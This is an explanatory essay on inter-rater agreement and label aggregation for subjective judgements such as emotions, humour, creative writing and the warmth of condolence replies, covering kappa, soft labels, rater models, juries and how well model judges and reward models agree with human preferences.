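Raters also draw the boundaries between emotions in different places. One of the Hemingway assistants sometimes marked anger and joy in the same sentence, while another never did. The first may have thought the two emotions compatible, or she may have given more labels in general. The GoEmotions data has enough raters to separate these explanations. For each rater, the researchers calculated the average difference between the number of labels the rater gave a comment and the average number other raters gave it. Most of the 76 raters with enough data were close to zero, but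 one gave nearly two extra labels per comment. Even after accounting for how many labels each rater tended to give, some were more inclined than others to mark particular neighbouring emotions together, such as sadness and grief.

A yes-or-no flag also hides differences in where raters set the cutoff. One rater may call any reply that is kind warm, while another reserves the word for replies that mention the dead person. They could agree completely about which replies are warmer and still disagree on hundreds of flags. Preference pairs avoid this problem because neither rater has to choose a cutoff.

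Missing answers can also look like disagreement. One of the Hemingway assistants labeled only 184 of the 1,677 units and left most of the others blank, although she could have chosen "no emotion". If the blanks count as "no", her F1 agreement with the other two assistants is only about .08 out of 1. On the 184 units she labeled, it is between .38 and .40.

The higher figure may not be the true one, because agreement between the other two assistants also rises on those 184 units, from .38 to .49. She had therefore labeled passages that people agree on more anyway, and nobody can tell how much of her improvement came from removing the blanks and how much from the easier passages. GoEmotions raters had a separate button for comments that were too unclear to label. Some never used it, while one used it for about 12.6% of comments. A developer who stores a blank, a "no" and a "can't tell" all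 as "not warm" can't separate them later.

Raters may disagree about whether an emotion is present or about how strong it is. Ten raters who all give a text 1 out of 3 for sadness produce the same average as five who give it 0 and five who give it 2, but only the second group disagrees about whether the text is sad. In the BRIGHTER data, disagreement about presence was about twice as high for fear as for anger on the researchers' measure. Among raters who found the emotion, disagreement about its strength varied much less across emotions. For the condolence replies, this suggests asking raters whether a reply is warm at all and, if so, how warm. If they disagree mostly about how warm it is, the yes-or-no flags may be fairly sound.

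Öhman and colleagues call these patterns signatures, not causes, because they only analysed existing answers. For example, someone who has just marked anger may find disgust easier to think of, in which case the overlap between the two would come partly from the order of the questions. The researchers advise keeping every rater's original answers under an anonymous code that stays the same across texts. Vote totals can't distinguish a blend of emotions from a dispute, and neither can a soft label, which keeps the spread of answers. If one person marks fear and anticipation, another marks fear and a third marks nothing, fear gets two votes and anticipation one. The totals are the same if two people mark fear and a third marks anticipation.

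### Agreement about jokes

In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) trained a small model to write jokes and asked three people to choose the funnier joke in each of 60 pairs. All three agreed on 19 pairs (31.7%). If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed on about 25%.

The result can be turned into something like kappa. When three people choose between two jokes, at least two must agree, so in every pair that isn't unanimous exactly one of the three possible pairings of raters matches. The average agreement between two raters is therefore

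.317 + .683 / 3 ≈ .545

and the agreement beyond chance is (.545 − .5) / .5, or about .09. Coin-tossers would be unanimous on 19 or more pairs roughly 15% of the time, so the test barely shows that these three people shared a sense of humour at all.

Ajayi and Mitra report an alpha of .412, which they describe as moderate, but they included their model judge as an extra rater. The judge agreed with individual human votes only 52.4% of the time, so including it should have lowered alpha, and .412 is hard to reconcile with the votes.

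The agreement is low even though the three raters were chosen from 12 candidates, partly because they agreed with others in a qualifying test. They were also all master's students in computer science or AI. However, many of the pairs contained two fairly good jokes. The raters would surely agree more often if half the pairs contained a joke that made no sense, so low agreement here doesn't mean that people can't tell good jokes from terrible ones.

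The model judge matched the majority of the three raters on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight, though the paper describes the result as well above chance. It's also unclear how much better a judge could have done, because the raters split two to one on more than two-thirds of the pairs, and replacing one rater might well have reversed the majority.

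*On the Wings of Imagination* (Shang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for cartoon captions, a kappa of .49. Twenty raters scored captions from seven methods on a scale of 1 ("not funny") to 5 ("very funny"). Cohen's kappa compares two raters, so this is presumably an average over pairs of raters.

The instructions probably account for some of the difference. Raters first decided whether a caption was relevant to the cartoon, and an irrelevant caption automatically scored 1. Imagine two raters who agree that 30 of 100 captions are irrelevant and give the other 70 random scores from 2 to 5. They match on the 30 irrelevant captions and, by luck, on about 17.5 of the others, so their observed agreement is .475. Each uses the score 1 for 30% of captions and each of the other scores for 17.5%, which makes the expected agreement .3² + 4 × .175² = .2125. Then

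κ = (.475 − .2125) / (1 − .2125) ≈ .33

These two raters have no shared sense of what is funny, yet their kappa is two-thirds of the one in the study. The study's kappa may well reflect some shared taste, but a single kappa for a two-step question can't show how much. The researchers could have found out by recalculating it for only the captions that both raters considered relevant.

### When the raters are clinicians

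Even trained clinicians sometimes disagree about how a chatbot should reply to someone in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in conversations involving serious mental health problems, suicide or emotional dependence on ChatGPT. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time.

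OpenAI calls agreement of 71% to 77% "fair" reliability and doesn't mention correcting for chance. If the clinicians considered half of the replies desirable, the correction gives a kappa between .42 and .54. If they considered 80% desirable, as in the condolence example, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa falls to between .09 and .28. The published range is therefore compatible with both moderate agreement and very little agreement beyond chance.

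The clinicians were also judging more than tone, since a desirable reply might have to direct someone to a crisis line or avoid confirming a person's delusion that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. These are closer to matters of professional practice than warmth is, so clinicians could be expected to agree on them more readily. If experts still differ on about a quarter of such replies, a developer has no reason to expect a panel of chaplains to agree almost perfectly on which condolences are warm.

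### Telling a different response from a mistake

Raters disagree partly because careful readers respond differently to the same reply, and partly because some raters don't read it, misunderstand the question or let a chatbot answer. The developer wants to keep the first kind of disagreement and remove the second, but both lower kappa in the same way.

Repeated items help to identify careless or tired raters. The developer shows each rater some replies twice, far enough apart that the rater is unlikely to remember the first answer. If two raters share a view of warmth and differ only through random slips, they should match each other about as often as each matches their own earlier answers. If each gives the same flag to 95 of 100 repeated replies but they match each other on only 80, random slips can account for about 5 of the 20 disagreements. The other 15 or so reflect a steady difference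 between the raters, which more attention wouldn't remove. If each rater repeated only 80 of their own answers, slips alone could explain all the disagreement, and shorter sessions might help. Placing some repeats near the end of a session would show whether tiredness is the problem.

This check misses anyone who is consistently wrong. A rater who flags every reply as warm without reading it will pass. The developer therefore also needs statistics on each rater, such as how often they flag replies as warm compared with how often other raters flag the same replies. Comparing different replies could mislead, because one rater may have received a colder batch. Time per reply is useful too, since nobody can read 120 words in two seconds. A few replies with an obvious rating, such as the cold "Sorry, who is this?", will catch people who aren't reading. These should include both warm and cold replies,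 or someone who flags everything as cold will pass.

Vague instructions produce a different pattern of disagreement. If the question is just "Is this reply warm?", some raters will look for tender words and others for anything that would help. They will consistently disagree about replies such as "I'll bring dinner on Thursday and leave it on the porch". Every rater may pass every attention test even though the label mixes two questions. To detect this, the developer can sort the disagreements by type of reply, or ask raters to copy out the phrase that decided their answer and add a sentence explaining why. Explanations such as "Offers real help" and "Never says anything about her mother" show that raters are using two standards, which can't be seen from the labels alone.

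A calibration round can settle which standard to use. All the raters label the same 50 replies separately, discuss the ones they disagreed on, and agree on changes to the instructions. They then label 50 new replies separately, and the developer calculates agreement on those. Reusing the first 50 would partly test whether raters remember the discussion. Discussing cases may help more than adding rules, as it did for the food-safety inspectors who disagreed less after reviewing each other's work. But the discussion can also lead raters to adopt the taste of the most confident person in the room. A rater who understood the question and still found a reply cold should keep that answer.

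Crowd workers who paste in chatbot answers are harder to detect because they can make the data look better. Chatbots tend to answer consistently, so such a worker may do well on repeated items. A chatbot can also write a fluent reason for each flag. Worst of all, workers who use the same chatbot will agree with each other, which raises kappa even though fewer people have actually judged the replies.

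The developer can run the same questions through popular chatbots and look for workers whose flags match the output unusually closely, especially on replies that other people disagree about. Other warning signs are reasons that would fit almost any condolence and long explanations that appear in the answer box all at once. These signs are not proof, because some people have taste close to a chatbot's and some write their notes in another window. A short supervised session, in which the worker labels new replies without access to other programs, gives better evidence. If the worker's flags change sharply in that session, the developer has good reason to doubt the earlier ones.

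Removing the raters who disagree most with the others nearly always raises kappa, but the higher figure describes only the raters who remain. Öhman and colleagues mention a similar effect in AffectNet, a database of photographs of faces. Agreement about how positive an expression was rose substantially once researchers kept only the images whose emotion category the raters had already agreed on. The calculation now excluded the photographs that people found ambiguous, so the rise did not mean that those photographs had become any easier to judge.

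The Hemingway assistant who left most of the book blank is a harder case, because there were good reasons to doubt her work. Ohman and Koufakou had seen her leave similar gaps in other research tasks, and the passages she did label weren't the obviously emotional ones. They concluded that she had engaged little with the instructions. But when they trained emotion classifiers without her labels, F1 fell slightly under every training method they tried. They kept her answers and treated the blanks as missing.

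With the condolence replies, the dissenter may be the person whose opinion matters most. If only one member of a five-person panel has recently lost a parent, the other four might flag a smooth, sympathetic paragraph as warm while she flags it as cold because she has received a dozen like it. A rule that removes the rater furthest from the majority would then remove the only bereaved reader. The developer should exclude people for evidence that they weren't doing the task, such as failing the obvious items or contradicting themselves on half the repeats. If she passes those checks, her flags belong in the data even if nobody else on the panel agrees.

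## Whose judgement should the label record?

In the last example, one of the five panel members was bereaved. If four had been, the same replies could have been flagged differently without anyone changing their mind. A developer therefore partly decides what "warm" will mean by choosing the raters and how to combine their answers.

### Trained writers and ordinary readers

In fiction, which text is preferred can depend on who judges it. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) hired 28 writers, almost all from master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. For each task, a writer received 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style and a summary of one passage, then wrote a version of that passage in 200 to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and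 Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and produced another 150.

The researchers then showed judges pairs of excerpts with the same content, one written by a person and one by a model, without revealing which was which. The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 131 college-educated readers from an online panel in the US and UK. Three writers and five readers judged each pair, and each group's verdict was its majority vote.

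The writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs, but the readers preferred it in only 44.0%. The abstract's claim that readers "consistently preferred" AI writing is too strong for this comparison, which shows no clear preference among them. They chose the human excerpt in 66 of 150 pairs, and if each choice were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six.

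Next, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time, and compared its excerpts with the human ones in 90 pairs. This time the writers preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2% of pairs, and the readers preferred it in 68.9%. Both groups also judged it closer to the author's own style about 80% of the time. The writers' preference for human work fell from 82.7% to 37.8%, and the different sets of authors and models in the two comparisons probably don't fully explain the drop. All three models date from 2024, so the 82.7% is a poor guide to how writers would judge newer models given only a prompt.

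The judges explained each choice in a few sentences. Readers tended to write that an excerpt flowed well, was easier to follow or was moving, without identifying what made it so. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences. The writers' explanations averaged 126 words, against 79 for the readers', and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and whether the emotion seemed earned. In one pair, two writers independently faulted the same excerpt for explaining too much.

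Agreement followed the same pattern. For writing quality, kappa was between .41 and .67 among the writers and between .07 and .22 among the readers. The readers' figures are easier to picture under two simplifying assumptions: that readers chose human and AI excerpts about equally often overall, and that every pair divided them in the same proportion. The share of readers on the larger side is then

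(1 + √κ) / 2

which gives 63% for a kappa of .07 and 73% for a kappa of .22. So the readers were not quite guessing, but on a typical pair a large minority would have chosen the other excerpt.

### The case for experts

Creativity researchers usually justify using expert judges with the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed in 1982. Under this technique, a poem or a collage is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. "Appropriate" means familiar with the field, so poets would judge poems. Each judge works alone, relies on a personal sense of what creative means, compares the pieces with one another and sees them in a different order from the other judges. Judges also rate qualities such as technical skill, so the researcher can check whether their creativity ratings merely reflect skill. A calibration round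 like the one for the condolence raters would break the technique's rules, because the judges' later agreement would partly come from the discussion.

Researchers who use this technique usually report the reliability of the panel's average rating, which can be high even when individual judges agree only weakly. If the ratings of any two judges correlate at r, the average of k judges has a reliability of

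k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With eight judges and a correlation of .30, the reliability of their average rating is 2.4 / 3.1, or about .77. That figure applies to a developer who trains on the average of all eight. Labels from a single poet are much noisier, so a developer who sends each text to only one can't rely on the .77 reported in a paper.

The technique also cannot show that the researcher picked the wrong observers, because it defines creativity by their agreement. Experts may agree because they took the same courses. Some of the writers raised this concern when Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed them later. One thought that the MFA pushes students to write in a specific and rather odd way, and another compared AI's sameness to "the homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs". The expert judges had also written the competing human excerpts. They didn't judge their own, but they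 may have favoured colleagues who had approached the task the same way.

Hospice chaplains are the obvious experts for the condolence replies, because they have seen which phrases hurt people. But they have also read hundreds of condolences and may be tired of a sentence that a widow is reading for the first time. Experts notice clichés because they have read so much, and this can make them worse at predicting how someone who has read little of the genre will react.

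### The case for readers and audiences

The argument for recording ordinary readers' judgement is that most writing is for them. If a developer wants stories that the general public will enjoy, it matters that many people find long sentences tiring, even if a novelist would call them impatient. A condolence reply is for the bereaved person alone, so a poet's or chaplain's approval is useful only as a clue to how that person will react.

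People can mistake ease of reading for quality, particularly when they are paid to work through a batch of texts. Even one of the trained writers admitted afterwards to having looked "primarily for just readability" and worried about choosing the easier text over the more unusual one. "Ordinary readers" can also be a narrow group. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's readers had all attended college, were born in the US or the UK and had perfect approval records on a site for paid studies. Such a group is unlikely to include someone whose husband died three weeks ago.

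A developer can also take labels from audience behaviour instead of raters, such as which stories people vote for, buy or finish. LitBench, a test set for judges of creative writing, takes its labels from Reddit votes. Such records are plentiful, and people don't produce them to please a researcher. But people can only vote for stories they see, and Spangher and colleagues found that a story's timing on Reddit predicted its upvotes better than its text did.

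Two other records of audience behaviour seem to conflict. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes a blind test by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence, in which 964 people voted on eight stories. An AI story came top, and the AI stories did better on average than the human ones. Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published books, in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than the others.

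Neither record measures the quality of the prose alone. Lawrence's voters chose to take part in a test of whether they could spot AI, so some were probably looking for signs of it as they read. Buyers pay before reading the book, so sales depend on the cover, the price, the reviews and the author's following. Someone who publishes AI-generated books in bulk may also spend very little promoting each one.

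The equivalent for condolences would be a thumbs-up button or the user's next message. A user who writes "thank you" may have found comfort or may just be polite, and one who closes the window may have been comforted enough to stop or may have taken offence. The people who click the button are probably not typical users. If the developer counts a longer conversation as a success, replies that end with a question will score well, whether or not users wanted to answer it.

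### What raters believe about the author

Chakrabarty and Dhillon hid the authorship of each excerpt because a byline can change a reader's verdict. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg measured this effect in *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). In their first study, each participant read one story, written by either a person or an AI model. The researchers told half of the participants that a human had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of the true author. Participants rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing than the human ones, but they gave higher ratings on both measures when they believed the author was human.

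The preprint of this study reports 1,498 participants. The journal version has 1,682 participants and six stories, half of them by AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) adds that AI stories with a human byline received the highest ratings.

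There were only three stories of each kind, so the AI stories' advantage could easily be specific to those stories. The evidence for the byline's effect is stronger, because it comes from comparing ratings of the same stories under different bylines. In two further studies, 905 people read a story of each kind and guessed which was which, but did no better than chance. Participants guessed better if they considered themselves knowledgeable about AI, but not if they considered themselves knowledgeable about fiction.

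Other experiments have found a similar penalty for an AI byline. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports on a study in which the penalty was very hard to remove. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes earlier work in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful when they believed a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them.

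But the size of the penalty depends on the text and the reader. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that an AI byline made readers less absorbed in contemporary fiction but not in science fiction. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, an experiment with 261 people, the penalty was largest for emotional and personal writing, and smaller among participants who knew more about AI. Online raters probably know more about AI than most bereaved people do, so they may underestimate how much colder a condolence would feel with an AI byline.

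The penalty may also affect people's ratings more than their behaviour. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown, then told half of their 654 participants that AI had written it and the other half that Brown had. After reading the first half of the story, participants who believed that AI had written it rated it lower, yet they offered about as much money and work as the others to read the ending. A developer would therefore see a larger effect of the byline in ratings than in behaviour.

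Removing the byline doesn't fully solve the problem, because raters can still guess who wrote a text. In *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one. They agreed less with those they attributed to a model, whether or not the attribution was correct. Typos, length and first-person pronouns affected both their guesses and their agreement. Because raters use such cues instead of guessing at random, the penalty can systematically bias the labels towards some texts, not just add noise. For example, a condolence with a typo might seem warmer than the same condolence without one.

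Guesses about which excerpts were written by AI may explain some of the trained writers' 82.7%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornamental phrases that let experts recognise AI text. If so, the writers might have marked down the excerpts generated before fine-tuning for their clichés, for seeming machine-written, or both. One writer said in an interview that "you want to always be picking the person".

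A developer could ask the condolence raters who they think wrote each reply and compare the flags, but a rater might guess "AI" because the reply already seemed cold. Assigning bylines at random, as Sears and Weisberg did, avoids this problem. For the final labels, it is simplest to give every reply the byline users will see.

### What a majority of three raters records

Even with the right raters, a small panel often gives the wrong impression of the group. Suppose 60% of bereaved readers find reply A warmer than reply B. If the developer asks three of them at random, the majority picks B when two or three of the three prefer it:

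3 × .4² × .6 + .4³ = .288 + .064 = .352

So about 35% of the time, the label records the opposite of what most readers think. A single rater would get it wrong 40% of the time, so tripling the number of ratings lowers the error rate by only about five percentage points. The table gives the chance of this error for other panels.

| How readers divide | One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Nine raters |
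|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |
| 75% to 25% | 25% | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% to 10% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |

The same arithmetic applies to Chakrabarty and Dhillon's readers. If they split between 63–37 and 73–27 on a typical pair, a panel of five would pick the less popular excerpt in roughly 12% to 26% of pairs. Such errors pull the overall result towards 50%, so the readers may have preferred the prompted models slightly more strongly than 44.0% suggests.

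Hiring more raters reduces the errors, but a majority vote still doesn't record how divided the raters were. With 101 raters, the majority would pick A about 98% of the time. The stored label would then be "A is warmer", the same as if every rater had preferred A.

### Keeping the spread

A soft label instead stores the share of annotators who chose each option, for example "60% prefer A". In Ohman and Koufakou's Hemingway labels, two annotators chose sadness and one chose surprise for the sentence "He was gone and the old man felt nothing". A majority vote would store only sadness. Their own hard label stores every emotion that at least one annotator chose, in this case both sadness and surprise. The soft label gives sadness 2/3 and surprise 1/3.

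To see why this matters in training, consider a common kind of reward model, which gives each reply a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(reader prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The best score difference is ln(.6/.4), or about 0.41, for a pair with a 60% target, and about 2.20 for a pair with a 90% target. A majority vote gives both pairs the same label, and training on that label alone would push both differences up without limit.

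In practice, a reward model is trained on many similar pairs, and conflicting labels on them limit the gap between its scores. If a single random rater judges each of 1,000 such pairs, around 600 labels will favour A-like replies and 400 B-like ones, and the model can learn that 60% share. Majority verdicts would inflate it to about 65% with three raters per pair and about 98% with 101. A developer with a budget for 3,000 judgements may therefore do better with one judgement on each of 3,000 pairs than with a majority verdict on 1,000. However, agreement can't be measured unless some pairs are rated more than once, so some repeat ratings are still worth paying for.

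Soft labels from three raters are also crude. They can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and if readers split 60–40 in favour of one item in a pair, that item's label will still be 1/3 or lower 35% of the time. But soft labels avoid presenting a 2–1 vote as settled.

Ohman and Koufakou tested whether this makes a better emotion classifier. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict eight emotions in *The Old Man and the Sea*, using either their hard labels or soft ones. In the better soft version, each annotator's vote also counted for more if the annotator had rated the emotion as intense. They measured F1, which scores yes-or-no predictions, and cross-entropy, which compares the model's probability q with the annotators' share p:

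−[p · ln q + (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)]

If 60% of people see sadness, a model that gives sadness a probability of .60 has a cross-entropy of .67. A model that gives it a probability of .99 has a cross-entropy of 1.85, although both would assign the label "sad".

| Training labels | F1 (higher is better) | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | .616 | .681 |
| Soft | .589 | .577 |
| Soft, weighted by intensity | .607 | .548 |

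The hard labels gave the best F1, and the soft labels gave probabilities much closer to the annotators' spread. This isn't surprising, since each kind of training did best on the measure most like it. The experiment used one book, three annotators and a single training run, so the .009 gap in F1 between the hard labels and the weighted soft ones could be luck. The difference in cross-entropy is large enough to take more seriously.

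Which result matters depends on the use. A developer who wants to pull every possibly sad sentence out of a collection needs yes-or-no answers and might prefer the hard labels. A developer training a reward model for condolences needs to distinguish a reply that pleases nearly everyone from one that divides people, so soft labels suit that use better.

### When a method assumes a right answer

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each rater's accuracy without an answer key, and illustrated it with anaesthetists' assessments of patients. The method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's. It calculates how often each rater matches those answers, then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters who matched more often. It repeats both steps until the numbers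 stop changing.

Suppose that the method has settled on an accuracy of 65% for two raters and 90% for a third, and that warm and cold replies are equally common. The first two flag a reply as warm and the third flags it as not warm. The odds that it is warm are

(.65/.35)² × (.10/.90) ≈ .38

or a probability of about 28%. The third rater outvotes the other two. If the question were whether a reply mentions the dead person by name, this would be an excellent way to handle people who skim.

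The calculation only makes sense if each reply really is warm or not warm and any rater who labels it otherwise is mistaken. The method also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose the five-person panel with one bereaved member agrees on 70 of 100 replies, and she alone flags the other 30 as cold. The method will estimate an accuracy of nearly 100% for the other four and about 70% for her, then give her labels almost no weight on the 30 replies where she knows something the others don't. The flags alone can't distinguish her from a careless rater, and labeling another 1,000 replies would only make the estimates more certain.

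A gentler model treats raters as strict or lenient instead of right or wrong. Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, write it as

ln(odds that rater a says yes to text x) = f(x) + b_a(x)

where f(x) represents the text and b_a(x) the rater's leniency, which may vary with the text. If f is 1 for some reply, a neutral rater has a 73% chance of calling it warm. A strict rater whose b is −1.5 has a 38% chance. Neither is wrong, and the developer can estimate both numbers. But someone must still decide how strict the final label should be.

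Many developers avoid the question by throwing away the texts that raters disagree about. This can be seen in an example where three raters judge each of 1,000 pairs of condolences. Readers split 90–10 on half of the pairs (the clear ones) and 60–40 on the other half (the contested ones). All three raters agree on 73% of the clear pairs and 28% of the contested ones. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, 365 clear pairs and 140 contested ones remain, so contested pairs fall from half of the data to just over a quarter.

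The surviving labels look better than they are. Among the contested pairs that remain, the share with the less popular reply as the unanimous winner is

.4³ / (.6³ + .4³) = .064 / .280 ≈ 23%

and these now carry the authority of a 3–0 vote. The clear pairs that remain are almost all right, so the filter does reduce the overall error rate. What it mostly removes are the finer comparisons. A model can learn from the rest that kindness beats rudeness, which it probably knew already. It will learn much less about whether to prefer "She is with God now" or "I keep thinking of her laugh", because people disagree about that. If the developer tests the model on unanimous pairs too, the results won't reveal the gap.

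### Judges fitted to individuals, and juries

A developer can train a model to predict each rater's answer separately instead of combining the answers. Bannihatti Kumar and her colleagues tried this with 720 verdicts on 48 stories. Three experts had each answered five yes-or-no questions about every story, such as whether it was original in form, and had explained their answers.

One method measures how much a small language model's verdict on a story changes when it reads an expert's explanation, compared with when it has only a code identifying that expert. A second model receives this difference, called a curiosity score, along with the story and the question, and predicts the expert's verdict. Across four model sizes, kappa between the predictions and the experts' verdicts was .36 to .43, compared with .11 to .17 for a baseline trained to write each expert's verdict and explanation.

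These results may overstate how well the model predicts an expert's verdicts. The formula for the curiosity score requires the expert's explanation, and it isn't clear how the researchers scored new verdicts without one. An explanation such as "the twist is one I've read many times" nearly reveals the verdict. If the model was given such explanations during testing, the results mainly show that it can recognise a verdict from its justification, which doesn't help with a story the expert hasn't read.

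In another test, the researchers trained the model on four questions and tested it on the fifth, originality of thought, where kappa was between .40 and .51. They describe this test as free of leakage, but it used the same 48 stories as the training. An expert who found a story original in form probably often found it original in thought, so the model could have done fairly well by memorizing which stories each expert liked. A stronger test would use stories that were not in the training data and withhold the explanations.

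If such judges did work, they would suit a product that adapts to each user, but a single model for everyone still needs one verdict per reply. *Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, proposes a way to reach one verdict on whether an online comment is toxic. Its model predicts how each annotator would rate a comment, using the comment, the annotator's identity and the annotator's demographic groups. The developer specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom half are women. The program fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts their ratings, and repeats this with many juries to find a typical verdict. When people who work on moderation composed juries for the study, their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

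The jury's composition can also determine the condolence flags. Suppose that 80% of general raters but only 40% of bereaved raters would call a polished reply warm. On a jury of twelve with six bereaved members, an average of 60% would call it warm, so the reply would usually count as warm. With ten bereaved members, the average falls to about 47%, and it usually wouldn't. The developer of a jury has to choose the number of bereaved members openly, whereas in an ordinary majority vote that number depends on who happened to sign up.

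But the jurors are predictions, so they can only be as good as the ratings behind them. If 40 raters share the 10,000 replies and three of them rate each reply, each rater supplies about 750 ratings, which may be enough to learn a person's habits. If only two of the 40 are bereaved, though, a jury with ten bereaved members will consist largely of copies of those two people, and the developer would do better to recruit eight more bereaved raters.

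## How often do model judges agree with people?

A panel of raters can flag 10,000 condolence replies, but reinforcement learning requires a score for every reply the model writes during training. Developers usually get those scores from another model, called the judge. They test the judge on pairs of texts that people have already labeled and count how often it picks the one people preferred. Random guessing would be right half the time. Published agreement rates for creative writing range from about 40% to about 80%, but the tests differ so much that 66% on one can be a better result than 78% on another.

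### Three kinds of judge

The easiest judge to set up is a general model with a prompt. The developer shows it the bereaved person's message and two replies, asks which reply is warmer, and tells it to finish with "A" or "B". In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tried several prompts for comparing stories. Some listed qualities such as imagery and tension, and others asked the model to predict which story got more upvotes on Reddit. For each family of models, they kept the prompt that did best on 500 spare pairs. They then showed every test pair in both orders, because judges can favour a story based on its position.

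A scoring reward model reads one text at a time and outputs a single number. To build one, the developer takes a language model, adds a layer that turns its internal state into a score, and trains it on preference pairs. As in the soft-label example, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a reader prefers one reply. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952, and another way to write it is

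P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If two texts have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The training loss for each pair is −ln P(chosen over rejected). It is 0.13 if the chosen text leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

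The formula assumes that one scale fits every text. If readers prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C by 9 to 1. But a group of readers could prefer a plain reply to a religious one, the religious one to an offer of dinner, and the offer of dinner to the plain reply, and no set of three scores can reproduce that cycle.

Generative reward models also learn from labeled comparisons, but they write their verdicts as text. Some write only "A" or "B". Others write out a comparison of the two texts before choosing, which takes more computing but gives the developer an explanation to read.

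### How noisy labels limit the score

Suppose that most readers prefer one reply in each pair, and that the recorded label matches this majority view 80% of the time. A judge that also matches it 80% of the time, with errors independent of the label's, agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

.8 × .8 + .2 × .2 = .68

So the judge scores 68%, and a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would score only 80%. The table shows the same effect for labels from one randomly chosen reader.

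| How readers divide | Another reader matches the label | A judge that always picks the majority's favourite matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 52% | 60% |
| 75% to 25% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 90% to 10% | 82% | 90% |

If readers split 90–10 on half the pairs in a test and 60–40 on the other half, a second reader would match a single reader's labels 67% of the time on average. The best possible judge, which always picks the majority's choice, would match them 75% of the time. A judge that scored 70% would be predicting the labels better than a person does.

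The arithmetic changes if the label's errors and the judge's errors are not independent. When both favour long replies, they tend to be wrong about the same pairs. If each matches the majority on 80% of pairs, their agreement could range from 60%, if they never err together, to 100%, if they always do, so high agreement can come from a shared bias.

### Scores close to guessing

In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues present WritingPreferenceBench, a test they first released in October 2025 and revised in January 2026. They wanted pairs of texts without obvious errors, so that a judge would have to respond to creativity, style and emotion.

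Two creative writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from poems to marketing emails, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts. Twenty models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic screen removed the roughly 15% of responses that had serious grammatical errors, contradicted facts or ignored the prompt. Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours and scored responses from 0 to 3, where 1 meant formulaic and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair of responses entered the test only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and a check found no confound such as a large difference in length. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

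Four scoring reward models averaged 52.7%, and 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%. The abstract compares these averages with 81.8% for generative reward models that reason first, but the results for all seven reward models show that 81.8% is one model's score in one language.

| Reward model | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
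| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scoring | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scoring | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | Scoring | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scoring | 46.8% | 51.2% |

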